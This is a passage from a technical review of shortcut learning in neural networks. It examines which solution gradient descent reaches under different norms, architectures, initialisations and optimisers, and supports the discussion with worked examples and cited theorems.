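Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, analyse a similar classifier. The core feature equals the label plus Gaussian noise of variance at least 1, while the shortcut has very little noise. Each example also has N coordinates of pure noise. When N is large, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly at right angles, so they work like the private coordinates above.

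A classifier that uses only the noisy core feature has to memorise the examples where that feature gives the wrong label, and these are a constant fraction of the training set. Sagawa and colleagues prove that some classifier without the core feature has a squared norm of at most γ₁² + γ₂n_min/σ², where n_min is the number of minority examples, σ² is the size of the noise and the γs are constants. This bound has the same form as 0.25 + 0.04m. Every classifier without the shortcut has a squared norm of at least γ₃n/σ², where n is the total number of examples. Both bounds now grow with the data, so which kind of classifier has the lower norm depends on the minority share.

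Their main theorem requires at least 100 minority examples and at least 2,000 majority examples for each of them, so at least 200,000 majority examples in total. With enough noise coordinates, the maximum-margin linear classifier, which is also the one with the smallest norm at a margin of 1, then gets at least two thirds of test examples wrong in the worst group. With no noise coordinates, under similar conditions and with training weighted so that each group counts equally, the worst-group error is below one quarter, because the classifier cannot memorise the minority examples and would make large errors on them if it relied on the shortcut.

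The effect also appears with less extreme numbers. In a simulation with 3,000 examples, 10% of them minority examples, the lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, from a small model, and the error levelled off at around 55% in large models. Sagawa and colleagues also trained ResNets of different widths to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where gender was the shortcut. The narrowest had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to fit every training picture exceeded 60%. All these models were trained with the weighted loss. Without the weighting, worst-group error was high at every model size, so overparameterisation is not its only cause.

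Discarding most of the majority examples helped much more than weighting. A large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the CelebA data had a worst-group error of 15.1%. The worked example shows the same effect. With 50 minority examples and a huge majority, the shortcut supplies 0.64 of the margin. If we cut the majority to 50, the least-norm classifier gives the shortcut no weight, because any weight on it would help one half of the data as much as it hurt the other.

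*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) extends this work to regularised regression. It proves a trade-off between reliance on the spurious feature and test loss, so some reliance can improve predictions on data like the training data.

### Core features that fit every example

A shortcut can help a classifier when the core feature is noisy. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, ask why a classifier would use one even when the core features alone separate the classes perfectly. In their simplest case, the core feature is the label itself and the shortcut takes two values, so the data consist of four distinct points. Majority examples have a margin of a + u and minority examples a − u, where a is the core feature's contribution and u is the shortcut's. Both margins must be at least 1, so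 any nonzero u requires a larger a. The least-norm classifier therefore ignores the shortcut, however rare the minority examples are.

Real data differ because fitting more examples takes a larger norm, even when no shortcut is present. Nagarajan and colleagues measured this for linear classifiers on random features of handwritten digits, and saw the same on CIFAR-10. They suspect that larger samples contain harder examples, but they take the growth as given. Let w_min be the least-norm weights that fit the minority examples using only the core features, let w_all be the same for all the examples, and let r = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖. They call the gap between these two norms a geometric skew. If r is small, it is cheaper to let the shortcut handle the majority and use the core features only for the minority. For a shortcut of size 1, the simplified form of their theorem bounds its weight w_sp in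 the least-norm classifier:

1 − 2√r ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/r − 1

As r approaches 0, the lower bound approaches 1. Reversing the shortcut then reduces the margin from about 1 to about -1, so the classifier gets the example wrong. As r approaches 1, the upper bound approaches 0.

We can check this against the worked example if we count the private coordinates as core features. With 50 minority examples and a huge majority, r is 1/3. The upper bound on the shortcut's part of the margin is then 2, and the true value is 0.64. The simplified lower bound is negative and therefore uninformative, but an intermediate step in the proof gives a lower bound of 0.29. The theorem thus establishes the direction of the effect better than its size, and Nagarajan and colleagues intend only to establish the direction. For deep networks, they offer the same reasoning as an intuition and support it with experiments. In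 one experiment, they added a line to each CIFAR-10 image, and the line's colour correlated with the image's class. A ResNet lost at least 10 percentage points of accuracy when the colours no longer matched the classes.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues, in *Don’t blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), prove that training can favour a shortcut even when a single core feature predicts the label perfectly. Their input has d coordinates: a shortcut of size B, a core feature equal to the label, and d − 2 coordinates of standard Gaussian noise. A model can reach zero loss using the core feature alone, with a squared norm of 1 for a margin of 1. But if B is large, using the shortcut adds almost nothing to the norm, and if d is large, memorising adds little too. To memorise the k minority examples, the model can multiply each example's noise vector by its label,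 add the results, and use a multiple of the sum as weights. This raises each minority margin in proportion to d, while the random disturbance to other examples grows only with √d.

Their theorem assumes that n is large enough, k is below n/10, d is at least C₁k log(3n) and B is above C₂√(d/k). Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), the least-norm classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature, and its accuracy on new minority examples is at most 50%. A corollary covers cases where d is smaller than n, so the classifier needs enough noise coordinates to memorise the minority but need not have more weights than examples.

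Puli and colleagues illustrate this with B = 10, d = 300 and 1,000 training examples, of which about 100 are minority examples. After 50,000 epochs the classifier fitted all the training data but scored below 40% on a test set where the shortcut was usually wrong. The theorem probably does not explain this run. Calculated as in the worked example, the squared norm of the shortcut solution is about 1/10² + 100 × 4/300 ≈ 1.34, compared with 1 for the core solution, and overlap between the noise vectors increases the norm needed for memorising. The classifier was probably still far from the least-norm solution.

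They propose replacing the usual loss with one that penalises overly large margins, so that all the margins become equal. When d is smaller than n, they prove that a classifier with exactly equal margins uses only the core feature. The result depends on that condition. The worked example has more weights than examples, and both pure solutions give every training example a margin of exactly 1, so equal margins do not rule out the shortcut.

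### Cases where the unwanted solution is larger

A network that memorises every example has no low-norm feature that fits most of them, so the norm it needs grows with the size of the whole training set. This is why memorisation is usually the high-norm solution in modular arithmetic. Besides the addition runs described earlier, Khanh and colleagues trained networks on multiplication modulo 97, where the average squared norm fell from 9,622 at memorisation to 394 after generalisation.

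These figures compare two moments in training, not the least norms at which a network could memorise or generalise. As the modulus for addition rose from 53 to 127, the number of training sums rose from about 1,400 to about 8,100, yet the squared norm at memorisation fell from 5,366 to 3,207. Everything else being equal, memorising more sums cannot require a smaller norm. The larger tasks took longer to memorise, which gave weight decay more time to shrink the weights. One run modulo 97 supports this explanation. It memorised at step 1,200 with a squared norm of 2,256, while the other nine memorised at step 800 with squared norms of around 3,900.

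Khanh and colleagues also report a reversed order for sparse parity, a task where the label depends on three of the input bits. The squared norm was 1.64 to 1.97 times larger at the end of training than when the network first fitted the data. But accuracy on new examples rose with training accuracy or slightly before it, so there was no separate memorising solution to compare, and the norm of a single solution probably just kept growing.

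Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, made a fairer comparison for addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels, so those networks could only memorise. To get networks that only generalise, they trained on large data sets and checked that over 95% of the output came from the known trigonometric method for modular addition. They then compared parameter norms at equal scores for the correct answer. The norm needed to memorise rose with the number of training examples, while the norm needed to generalise stayed flat.

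The norms of the two solutions should therefore cross as the training set grows, as they do at 94 examples in the linear case. Varma and colleagues put the crossover below about 1,500 training sums out of 12,769 possible ones. Memorising has the lower norm for training sets smaller than the crossover, so even in the standard example of a high-norm unwanted solution, which solution has the lower norm depends on the amount of data. It also varies between runs, because different random starts lead to versions of the same method with different norms.

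Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, object that networks can generalise on modular arithmetic while their norm rises, even without weight decay. Their clearest cases come from distillation, where a network learns from the output probabilities of another network that has already generalised. Networks trained on the true labels alone, without weight decay, did not generalise within 15,000 iterations. The rising-norm cases show that generalisation does not require a falling norm, but this does not contradict Varma and colleagues, because a network can learn the more efficient method and then increase its confidence by enlarging its weights.

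### How the architecture changes the comparison

Rescaling a ReLU unit's weights, as described earlier, changes the norm but not the function. If the unit's incoming and outgoing weights have norms a and b, rescaling can lower their contribution to the squared norm to 2ab but no further. A fair comparison uses the smallest norm at which the network can compute each function, not the norms that training produced.

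These smallest norms also depend on the architecture. Suppose we keep the worked example's data but build each weight w as a product of two trainable numbers, w = u₁u₂. The smallest possible value of u₁² + u₂² is 2|w|. The core solution's squared norm is still 4, but the shortcut weight now contributes 1 and each memorised example 0.4, so the shortcut solution has the lower norm only up to 7 minority examples instead of 93. With three factors per weight, the limit is 2. For 50 minority examples, the shortcut solution has the lower norm in the original model and the higher norm in the other two, although all three models can represent exactly the same classifiers.

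Batch normalisation can make the comparison almost meaningless for some layers, because it cancels nearly any rescaling of the weights just before it.

The choice of norm also matters. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that certain two-layer networks for modular addition generalise if they fit the training data with a small ℓ∞ norm, meaning that no single weight is large. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) derives the features that networks learn on such tasks by finding the solution with the largest margin. Both results favour the structured solution, but only for particular architectures and tasks, so they cannot establish which solution has the lower norm for a ResNet trained on photographs.

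Finally, comparing the norms of two networks is only fair if their margins match. Ignoring biases, scaling up all the weights in the seven-layer CNN from the border experiments by the same factor until the squared norm doubles would raise every margin about elevenfold, so a network with twice the squared norm of another may only be more confident.

### What a low norm implies about training

The term "low-norm shortcut" is clear if it means that the smallest norm of any shortcut solution is below the smallest norm of any structured solution, for the same architecture, data and margin. Some shortcut solutions will still have larger norms than some structured ones, because the weights of a ReLU network can be rescaled to increase their norm without changing the network's output.

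Even a correct claim of this kind doesn't establish that training reaches the lower-norm solution. In the worked example with 9,500 majority and 500 minority examples, the least-norm classifier relies mainly on the core feature, which contributes about 0.83 to the margin on majority examples, against about 0.16 from the shortcut. If all the weights start at zero, one step of full-batch gradient descent on the logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy) moves each weight in proportion to the average of the label times its feature. That average is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 for the shortcut and 0.5 for the core feature. The shortcut's effect on the score is therefore proportional to 2 × 1.8 = 3.6, against 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the core feature, which makes it about 14 times larger. After that step, the classifier gets every majority example right and every minority example wrong, a training error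 of 5%. If we count that as a solution, training reaches the shortcut first, although the shortcut is the higher-norm solution.

Further training can take a long time to undo this. For the four-point data, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that under gradient flow on an exponential loss, the ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the core feature's shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is training time. Going from t = 1,000 to t = 1,000,000 therefore about halves the ratio. The ratio also starts larger when the minority is rarer. A classifier with a small remaining shortcut contribution still gets all four points right, so it has not reached a shortcut solution, but it can fail if the shortcut becomes stronger at test time.

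A shortcut can also have the lower norm and still be inaccessible. The sharp minimum described earlier had the lower norm, but gradient descent with a large step size almost never settles in it. Inferring accessibility from the norm requires a proof that training from the usual initialization approaches the least-norm solution, and a convergence rate showing that it gets close enough within the training budget.

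## Settings where the endpoint of gradient descent is known

For several simple models, a proof identifies the interpolant at which training ends, usually as the one that minimises some norm. One can then calculate whether that interpolant is a shortcut. The norm, which is not always the parameter norm, depends on the loss, the starting point and the optimiser. It can be the ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), the ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute values), the ℓ∞ norm (the largest absolute value) or something in between.

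Most of the differences appear in a problem with a single training example. We use the earlier two-weight model with the sizes swapped, so the shortcut has size 2 and the core feature has size 1. The target is still 1, so the weights fit the example when 2w₁ + w₂ = 1. To test which feature the model follows, we reverse the sign of the shortcut, which makes the output −2w₁ + w₂. If this output is negative, the model follows the shortcut.

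### Linear regression from zero

Let the rows of X be the training inputs and let y hold the targets. The gradient of ½‖Xw − y‖² is Xᵀ(Xw − y), a weighted sum of training inputs. Gradient descent from w = 0 only ever adds such sums, so w stays in the span of the inputs. If some interpolant exists and the step size is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ, the steps converge to a point w* with Xw* = y. Now take any other interpolant w′. Since X(w′ − w*) = 0, the difference w′ − w* is perpendicular to every training input, and therefore to w*. By Pythagoras,

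‖w′‖² = ‖w*‖² + ‖w′ − w*‖²

so w* has the smallest ℓ2 norm of all interpolants. From a different start, the same argument shows that training ends at the interpolant nearest that start.

In the single-example problem, training from zero ends at (0.4, 0.2). The shortcut contributes 0.8 of the output, and reversing it changes the output to −0.6, so the model follows the shortcut. In general, each feature's contribution is proportional to its squared size, so when both features always agree with the label, the larger one contributes more. If training starts at (0, 1) instead, the weights don't change, because the model already fits the example using the core feature alone.

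The proof also applies to the previous section's classifiers with private noise coordinates. Their least-norm solutions give every training example a margin of exactly 1, so gradient descent from zero converges to them when the loss is squared error and the labels are ±1. With 9,500 majority and 500 minority examples, the eigenvalues of XXᵀ run from 100 to about 42,000. At a step size of one over the largest eigenvalue, the slowest-shrinking component of the error falls by a factor of 1,000 in about 2,900 steps, so the shortcut's early lead in that example disappears within a few thousand steps.

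### Separable classification

When a linear classifier can get every example right, enlarging its weights always lowers the logistic loss. The weights therefore grow forever, and only their direction can converge. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that for any separable data set, any start and a small enough constant step size,

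w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the vector of least ℓ2 norm that gives every example a margin of at least 1, and ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t. The direction of w(t) therefore converges to that of ŵ, the maximum-margin classifier. Each example contributes to the gradient with a weight of roughly e^(−margin), so as the margins grow, the examples with the smallest margins supply nearly all of the gradient. w then becomes a positive combination of those examples alone, which is the condition that defines ŵ.

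With exponential loss, unlike in regression, the starting weights don't affect the features' relative contributions in the limit. Suppose that we train the single-example model by gradient flow on this loss, starting from the core-only weights (0, 1), where squared error would leave it. The weights grow without limit in the direction (2, 1), and the model comes to rely mainly on the shortcut. The core feature's contribution, as a fraction of the shortcut's, is 0.34 at time 10⁶ and 0.29 at time 10¹², and it approaches 0.25.

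Those two times also show how slow the convergence is. For almost every data set, Soudry and colleagues bound the distance to the maximum-margin direction by a constant over log t, while the loss falls like 1/t. Nagarajan and colleagues proved the same 1/log t rate for their four-point data. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) improved the rate to log(t)/√t for linear models with exponential loss by increasing the step size as the gradients vanish. They also showed that gradient descent need not converge to the maximum-margin direction when the tail of the loss falls too slowly.

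The theorems of Sagawa and colleagues and of Puli and colleagues about least-norm classifiers therefore give the direction that gradient descent on an unweighted logistic loss converges to from any starting point, but not its direction after T steps. A large margin does not protect against shortcuts either. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, explains that standard bounds guarantee good generalisation for large-margin classifiers, but these bounds apply to new examples from the training distribution P, where the shortcut still works.

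### Diagonal linear networks

Gradient descent on a linear model can reach a different endpoint if the model's weights are computed from other parameters. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) studies models in which each weight is wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², and training adjusts u and v. These models can represent the same functions as linear regression. All entries of u and v start at the same value α, so the model's output starts at zero.

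Gradient flow on half the squared error changes u and v at rates proportional to their current values. If e is the output minus the target,

duᵢ/dt = −2e xᵢuᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = 2e xᵢvᵢ

Each uᵢ is therefore α times an exponential, each vᵢ is α times the inverse of that exponential, and their product stays at α². When training on one example ends, this gives

wᵢ = 2α² sinh(xᵢν)

where sinh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/2 and ν is a single number, chosen so that the output equals the target. With more examples, xᵢν becomes a sum with one such number for each example.

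For the features (2, 1), starting at α = 1 gives ν ≈ 0.099. Because sinh is almost linear at such small values, the weights are nearly proportional to the features and end at about (0.400, 0.199), close to the minimum-ℓ2 solution (0.4, 0.2). Starting at α = 0.01 gives ν ≈ 4.26. There sinh(2ν) is 70 times sinh(ν), so the weights end at about (0.496, 0.007), close to the minimum-ℓ1 solution (0.5, 0).

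Woodworth and colleagues prove the general version. If gradient flow reaches an interpolant, it is the one that minimises the sum over i of α²q(wᵢ/α²), where

q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2)

Near zero q(z) is about z²/4, so a large α gives the ℓ2 norm. Far from zero it grows like |z| log|z|, and a small enough α gives the ℓ1 norm. Their theorem also covers starts in which different features have different scales, as long as none of them is exactly zero. In the single-example problem the formula gives these endpoints:

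| Start of shortcut's u and v | Start of core feature's u and v | Final weights (w₁, w₂) | Output with shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0.400, 0.199) | −0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | (0.496, 0.007) | −0.99 |
| 0.01 | 1 | (0.0002, 0.9996) | +1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | (0.25, 0.50) | 0.00 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | (0.496, 0.007) | −0.99 |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | +1.00 |

The last row follows from the equations for u and v, not from the theorem. If the shortcut's u and v start at zero, their rates of change are zero and they never move. A random start would almost never contain an exact zero, but in the third row, starting the shortcut's weights at a hundredth of the core feature's is enough to make the model ignore the shortcut. The data and the loss are the same in every row. In the third, fourth and fifth rows, the ratio between the two starting values is also the same, and only their overall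 scale changes.

The α required depends on the features. If the shortcut were only 10% larger than the core feature (1.1 against 1), the core weight would still be 0.29 at α = 0.01 and 0.07 at α = 10⁻⁶. Woodworth and colleagues prove that an exponentially small α always suffices for the ℓ1 limit, and that some problems require it. In their experiments with deep non-linear networks, standard initialisations were near the edge of the regime where the NTK stays fixed, so the small-start limit may describe ordinary training poorly.

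A small initialization can also lead training away from the shortcut. In the classifier from the previous section (shortcut 2, core feature 0.5, private noise 10) with a huge majority, the minimum-ℓ2 solution follows the shortcut for up to 93 minority examples. With m minority examples, the shortcut solution has an ℓ1 norm of 0.5 + 0.2m and the core solution has an ℓ1 norm of 2, so the minimum-ℓ1 solution uses only the shortcut up to m = 7 and only the core feature from m = 8. With 50 minority examples, a diagonal network trained with squared error follows the shortcut if the initialization scale α is large and ignores it if α is tiny.

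### When training ends at the solution with the larger norm

In ordinary regression, gradient flow ends at the interpolant nearest its start. Woodworth and colleagues show that it doesn't end at the nearest one in the space of u and v. For the single-example problem at α = 0.01, the nearest interpolant has a core weight of about 0.0003, while training reaches 0.007.

In deeper models, the solution that gradient descent reaches differs more from the one with the smallest parameter norm. Woodworth and colleagues prove that, with squared error, training from a tiny initialisation minimises the ℓ1 norm of the weights at every depth from two upwards. In a diagonal network with three layers, where each weight is wᵢ = uᵢ³ − vᵢ³, the smallest squared parameter norm that produces wᵢ is |wᵢ|^(2/3), so minimising the parameter norm would mean minimising the sum of these terms instead.

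This matters for shortcut accessibility. With 5 minority examples in the same classifier, the two solutions compare as follows:

| Solution | Squared parameter norm, three layers | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut plus memorising | 2.34 | 1.5 |
| Core feature alone | 1.59 | 2.0 |

The shortcut solution has the larger parameter norm, as in Truong and Truong's Definition 2.2, but gradient flow from a small enough initialization still converges to it. Training can therefore reach a high-norm shortcut without noise or weight decay. This happens because training here favors the solution with the smaller ℓ1 norm, which is the shortcut. Truong and Truong do not propose this cause.

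The example is a special case because every feature starts at the same scale and the model is linear in its inputs. The ordering also holds only for 3 to 7 minority examples. With 2 or fewer, the shortcut has the lower parameter norm, and with 8 or more, training ends at the core feature.

### Homogeneous networks

For deeper networks the main result concerns homogeneous models, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. ReLU networks without biases have this property. Lyu and Li proved the result in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019), and Ji and Telgarsky later removed one of its assumptions. Suppose that gradient flow on the logistic or exponential loss at some point classifies every example correctly with a low enough loss. The loss then goes to zero, the weights grow without limit, and their direction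 converges to a KKT point of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to a margin of at least 1 on every example

KKT stands for Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, who gave conditions that any solution of such a problem must satisfy. Here, θ must be a non-negative combination of the margin gradients of examples whose margin is exactly 1. For a linear classifier the problem is convex, so the conditions guarantee the maximum margin. Most networks make the problem non-convex, and then a KKT point guarantees only that no small change lowers the norm to first order.

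For the diagonal network with features (2, 1) and wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², there are exactly two kinds of KKT point, one using the shortcut alone with a squared norm of 0.5, and one using the core feature alone with a squared norm of 1. The theorem guarantees that training ends at one of these but doesn't determine which. That depends on the dynamics. The shortcut's u grows as the square of the core feature's u, so any start in which the shortcut's u is positive eventually leads to the shortcut solution.

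Even when the limit is the shortcut, gradient flow can take a very long time to approach it. Suppose the shortcut's u and v start at 0.01 and the core feature's at 1, as in the third row of the table of starts, but with exponential loss. When the margin reaches 30, the shortcut still supplies less than 1% of it. The two contributions become equal only at a margin of 10,000, where the loss is e^(−10,000). Gradient flow would take more than 10^4,300 units of time to get there, so the model would follow the core feature throughout any practical training run.

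In *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) worked out whether the KKT point has the maximum margin for several architectures. It always does in fully connected linear networks of any depth, but in a ReLU network with one hidden layer it may not even be a local optimum, meaning arbitrarily small changes to the weights can give a lower norm with the same margin.

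Their counterexample has two hidden units and two inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labeled +1. If the first unit starts out active on both inputs, with a positive output weight, and the second is active on neither, the second unit never receives a gradient. The first then has to fit both inputs by itself, although they point in nearly opposite directions. At a margin of 1, its squared norm is 8. If each unit fit one input instead, the total squared norm would be about 3.9. The ratio between the two norms grows without bound as the inputs get closer to pointing in opposite directions.

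Vardi and colleagues stress that this happens with constant probability over random starts. For Gaussian weights and these two inputs, the probability is about 0.6%, counting either unit as the inactive one. This rules out a general theorem of margin maximisation, but it does not show that bad KKT points are common in wide networks, where some other unit would probably be active on those inputs.

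### A theorem that three extra examples break

In *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021) found conditions under which a non-linear network reaches the global maximum margin. Their network has one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. The data are linearly separable and symmetric, so for every input x the training set also contains −x with the opposite label. With h hidden units, gradient flow from sufficiently small initial weights converges to the maximum-margin linear classifier with probability at least 1 − 2^(1−h). The theorem does not specify how small the initial weights must be, and the threshold can depend on their random draw.

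The symmetry matters because it makes every maximum-margin network linear. Without it, a non-linear classifier can have a larger margin than any linear one, and gradient flow may still end at a linear one. Lyu and colleagues show that one can force this on any linearly separable data set by adding three examples, all labelled +1. If w* is the direction of the best linear classifier and w⊥ is a direction perpendicular to it, the additions are

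Hw*, εw* + Kw⊥ and εw* − Kw⊥

with H and K large and ε small. The first example is so long that it dominates the average of label times input, and while the weights are small this average determines where the hidden units turn. They line up with w* or against it. The other two examples give the non-linear classifiers their advantage in margin, but training doesn't find those classifiers. It converges to a network that acts as a single unit, with a linear boundary and a suboptimal margin.

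The change involves only three examples, but the theorem requires them to be large. The construction also contains no planted shortcut. It does show that the maximum margin is an unreliable guide to what a non-linear network will use. If the shortcut is linear and the core feature isn't, training could end at the shortcut even when the core feature gives the larger margin.

### ReLU regression and very wide networks

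For ReLU networks trained with squared error, the known results depend on how close the inputs are to perpendicular to one another. When the inputs are exactly perpendicular, Boursier and colleagues proved in 2022 that gradient flow ends at the minimum-ℓ2 interpolant. For worst-case inputs, no such description exists, even for a single unit. In *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026), Lai, Wang and colleagues study random high-dimensional inputs, which are nearly perpendicular. They prove that gradient descent on networks with one or two ReLU units and fixed output signs ends near the minimum-ℓ2 solution but not at it. The distance is of order √(n/V), where n is the number of examples and V is the total variance of the inputs.

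The distance between the two solutions goes to zero as V grows, and Lai and colleagues describe them as very close. But the minimum-ℓ2 solution goes to zero too. If the labels have a fixed size and a fixed share of them is positive, its norm is also of order √(n/V), so the distance need not shrink relative to that norm.

The conditions also exclude most of the data relevant to this question. The effective dimension of the inputs must exceed a constant times n², where n is the number of examples. There are 50,000 bordered photographs, so n² is 2.5 billion, but each photograph has only 3,072 input values. The second condition is that every direction must have less than 1/n^1.5 of the total variance, up to a constant. For 1,000 examples that is about one part in 32,000, and a conspicuous shortcut shared by most of the examples would account for far more.

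Results for very wide networks cover more realistic architectures, but most of them identify the endpoint less precisely. In *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026) consider models with infinitely many hidden units or attention heads, whose starting weights cover the whole parameter space. They prove that if gradient flow converges, its limit is a global minimum of the training loss. Their theorem extends earlier ones, which mainly covered ReLU-like and bounded activations, to smoother activations such as GELU and to a single attention layer. But a shortcut interpolant and a structured one are both global minima, so the theorem does not distinguish between them. Chizat and Bach had already identified the limit more precisely for infinitely wide two-layer networks with logistic loss, where it maximises the margin relative to a norm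 on functions.

Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, identify the endpoint for networks whose units square their inputs. The output of these networks depends on the weights W only through the matrix WWᵀ. They calculate, partly non-rigorously, that with weight decay and enough units, training converges to the global minimum of the regularised loss over all matrices of that form. Weight decay on W penalises the trace of WWᵀ, which favours solutions that use few directions. As in the diagonal networks, this helps only if the core features are the ones that need few directions.

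### How the optimiser changes the norm

Gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss most for a given ℓ2 step length. Measuring the step by the ℓ1 norm instead gives coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, and the ℓ∞ norm gives sign gradient descent, which moves every weight by the same amount. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) proves that in homogeneous networks each of these methods leads to KKT points of the margin problem for its own norm. For linear classifiers this problem is convex, so each method ends at the least-norm classifier for its norm.

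The choice matters a great deal in the classifier with private noise coordinates. With a huge majority, the number of minority examples needed before the least-norm classifier gets new minority examples right is:

| Norm | Method that minimises it | Minority examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Coordinate descent | 8 |
| ℓ2 | Gradient descent | 94 |
| ℓ∞ | Sign gradient descent | 1 |

The ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest weight, so memorising ten thousand examples requires no larger a norm than memorising one. The least-norm classifier therefore memorises nearly everything. It puts no weight on the shortcut, because any such weight would reduce the margin on either the minority or the majority. However, the margin on a new example is only 0.05, and if the noise in different examples overlapped, this much memorising could easily outweigh the core feature.

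Adam, the most common optimiser for neural networks, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, which makes it resemble sign gradient descent. Muon, a newer optimiser used in training large language models, adjusts the update to a whole weight matrix so that the update's singular values, which measure its strength along perpendicular directions, are roughly equal. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove that Adam tends to KKT points for the ℓ∞ norm and that Muon tends to KKT points for the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value across all the weight matrices. They assume that the learning rate decays, that the direction of the weights converges, and that the activations are smooth, which excludes ordinary ReLU.

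Gronich and Vardi also cite Xie and Li's result that the limit points of AdamW satisfy the KKT conditions for minimising the loss under a bound on the ℓ∞ norm. In their norm-hierarchy experiments, Truong and Truong trained their main network with AdamW but ranked solutions by the squared ℓ2 norm. If Xie and Li's result applies there, the ranking used the wrong norm, which might be one reason why the norms followed the theory while the accuracies did not.

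All the results for Adam and Muon depend on how ε is treated, a small constant that both optimisers add to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Gradients vanish as training on separable data continues, so ε eventually dominates the denominator. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, prove that Muon as implemented in practice then behaves like gradient descent and ends at the ℓ2 maximum margin on linear problems. One of their examples is a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, the same sizes as the shortcut and core feature above. The ℓ2 solution has weights of 0.4 and 0.2, while the spectral solution has ⅓ and ⅓. If ε is set to zero but Muon still equalises singular values only approximately, training can end at neither solution. With one round of the simplest version of that approximation, the ratio of the two weights is 1.57.

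Gronich and Vardi leave out ε because it is negligible during real training. The step-size limit in Wu and colleagues' theorem supports that choice. For logistic loss without momentum, the limit is 4ε/(R²u), where R is the largest input norm and u is at least 485 under Muon's default settings. With the default ε of 10⁻⁷ and inputs of norm 1, the limit is below one billionth. The spectral norm is probably the better guide at ordinary step sizes, as long as training stops before the gradients become comparable to ε.

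In experiments, the choice of optimiser affects how much a network relies on shortcuts, but results conflict on which optimiser leads to less reliance. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared Adam with SGD on standard benchmarks, including Waterbirds and CelebA, and found better worst-group accuracy with Adam. They also proved that, for a two-layer network trained on clusters of Gaussian data, gradient flow learns a linear rule using one feature, while sign gradient descent uses both features. The proof assumes unlimited data, a loss that is linear in the output and a fixed last layer.

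In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added one pixel to each training picture of a handwritten digit, in a position that revealed the label. When they tested on digits without the pixel, SGD did better than Muon if the training pixel had been faint, and Muon did better if it had been bright. They suggest that SGD concentrates on whichever feature is stronger, while Muon learns both at once, so SGD is safer only when the digit is the stronger feature. They compared each network's peak accuracy during training, which can be found only by testing on pictures without the pixel. The comparison therefore doesn't show where either optimiser ends.

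## Solutions that exist but cannot be reached from a given start

The theorems about where training ends apply to models simple enough to solve. For a wider range of networks, researchers have proved weaker results, which show that training from a given start never reaches a certain solution even though the network can represent it. If that solution is the structured one, training can end at a shortcut, and if it is the shortcut, (A5) is false.

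### A quantity that gradient flow conserves

Consider one hidden unit in a ReLU network with a single output. The unit adds a·max(0, w·x) to the output, where w holds its input weights and a is its output weight. Let gᵢ be the rate at which the loss changes with the output on example i. Then

∂L/∂a = Σ gᵢ max(0, w·xᵢ) and ∇_w L = a Σ gᵢ xᵢ

where the second sum covers only the examples with w·xᵢ > 0. The inner product of w with the second gradient equals a times the first. Under gradient flow, ‖w‖² changes at the rate −2w·∇_w L and a² changes at the rate −2a ∂L/∂a, so the two rates are equal and the difference

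‖w‖² − a² = c

stays constant throughout training. This holds for every hidden unit separately, whatever the data.

If c is negative, a² can never fall below |c|, so a can never change sign. Suppose the network is a single unit with one input, starting at a = 1 and w = 0.5, with one training example that has x = 1 and target −1. Then c = 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, and |a| can never fall below √0.75 ≈ 0.866. A perfect fit exists, for instance at a = −1 and w = 1, but it needs a negative a, which gradient flow cannot reach from this start. Gradient flow on half the squared error lowers both weights until w reaches zero after about 0.45 units of time, with a at 0.866. The unit's output and gradient are then both 0, so training stops with an error of 1.

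Swapping the two starting weights changes the result. At a = 0.5 and w = 1 the unit computes the same function as before and has the same parameter norm, but c is +0.75. Now a can cross zero, and gradient flow reaches a perfect fit with a ≈ −0.83 and w ≈ 1.20. So neither the initial function nor the initial norm determines which solutions are reachable.

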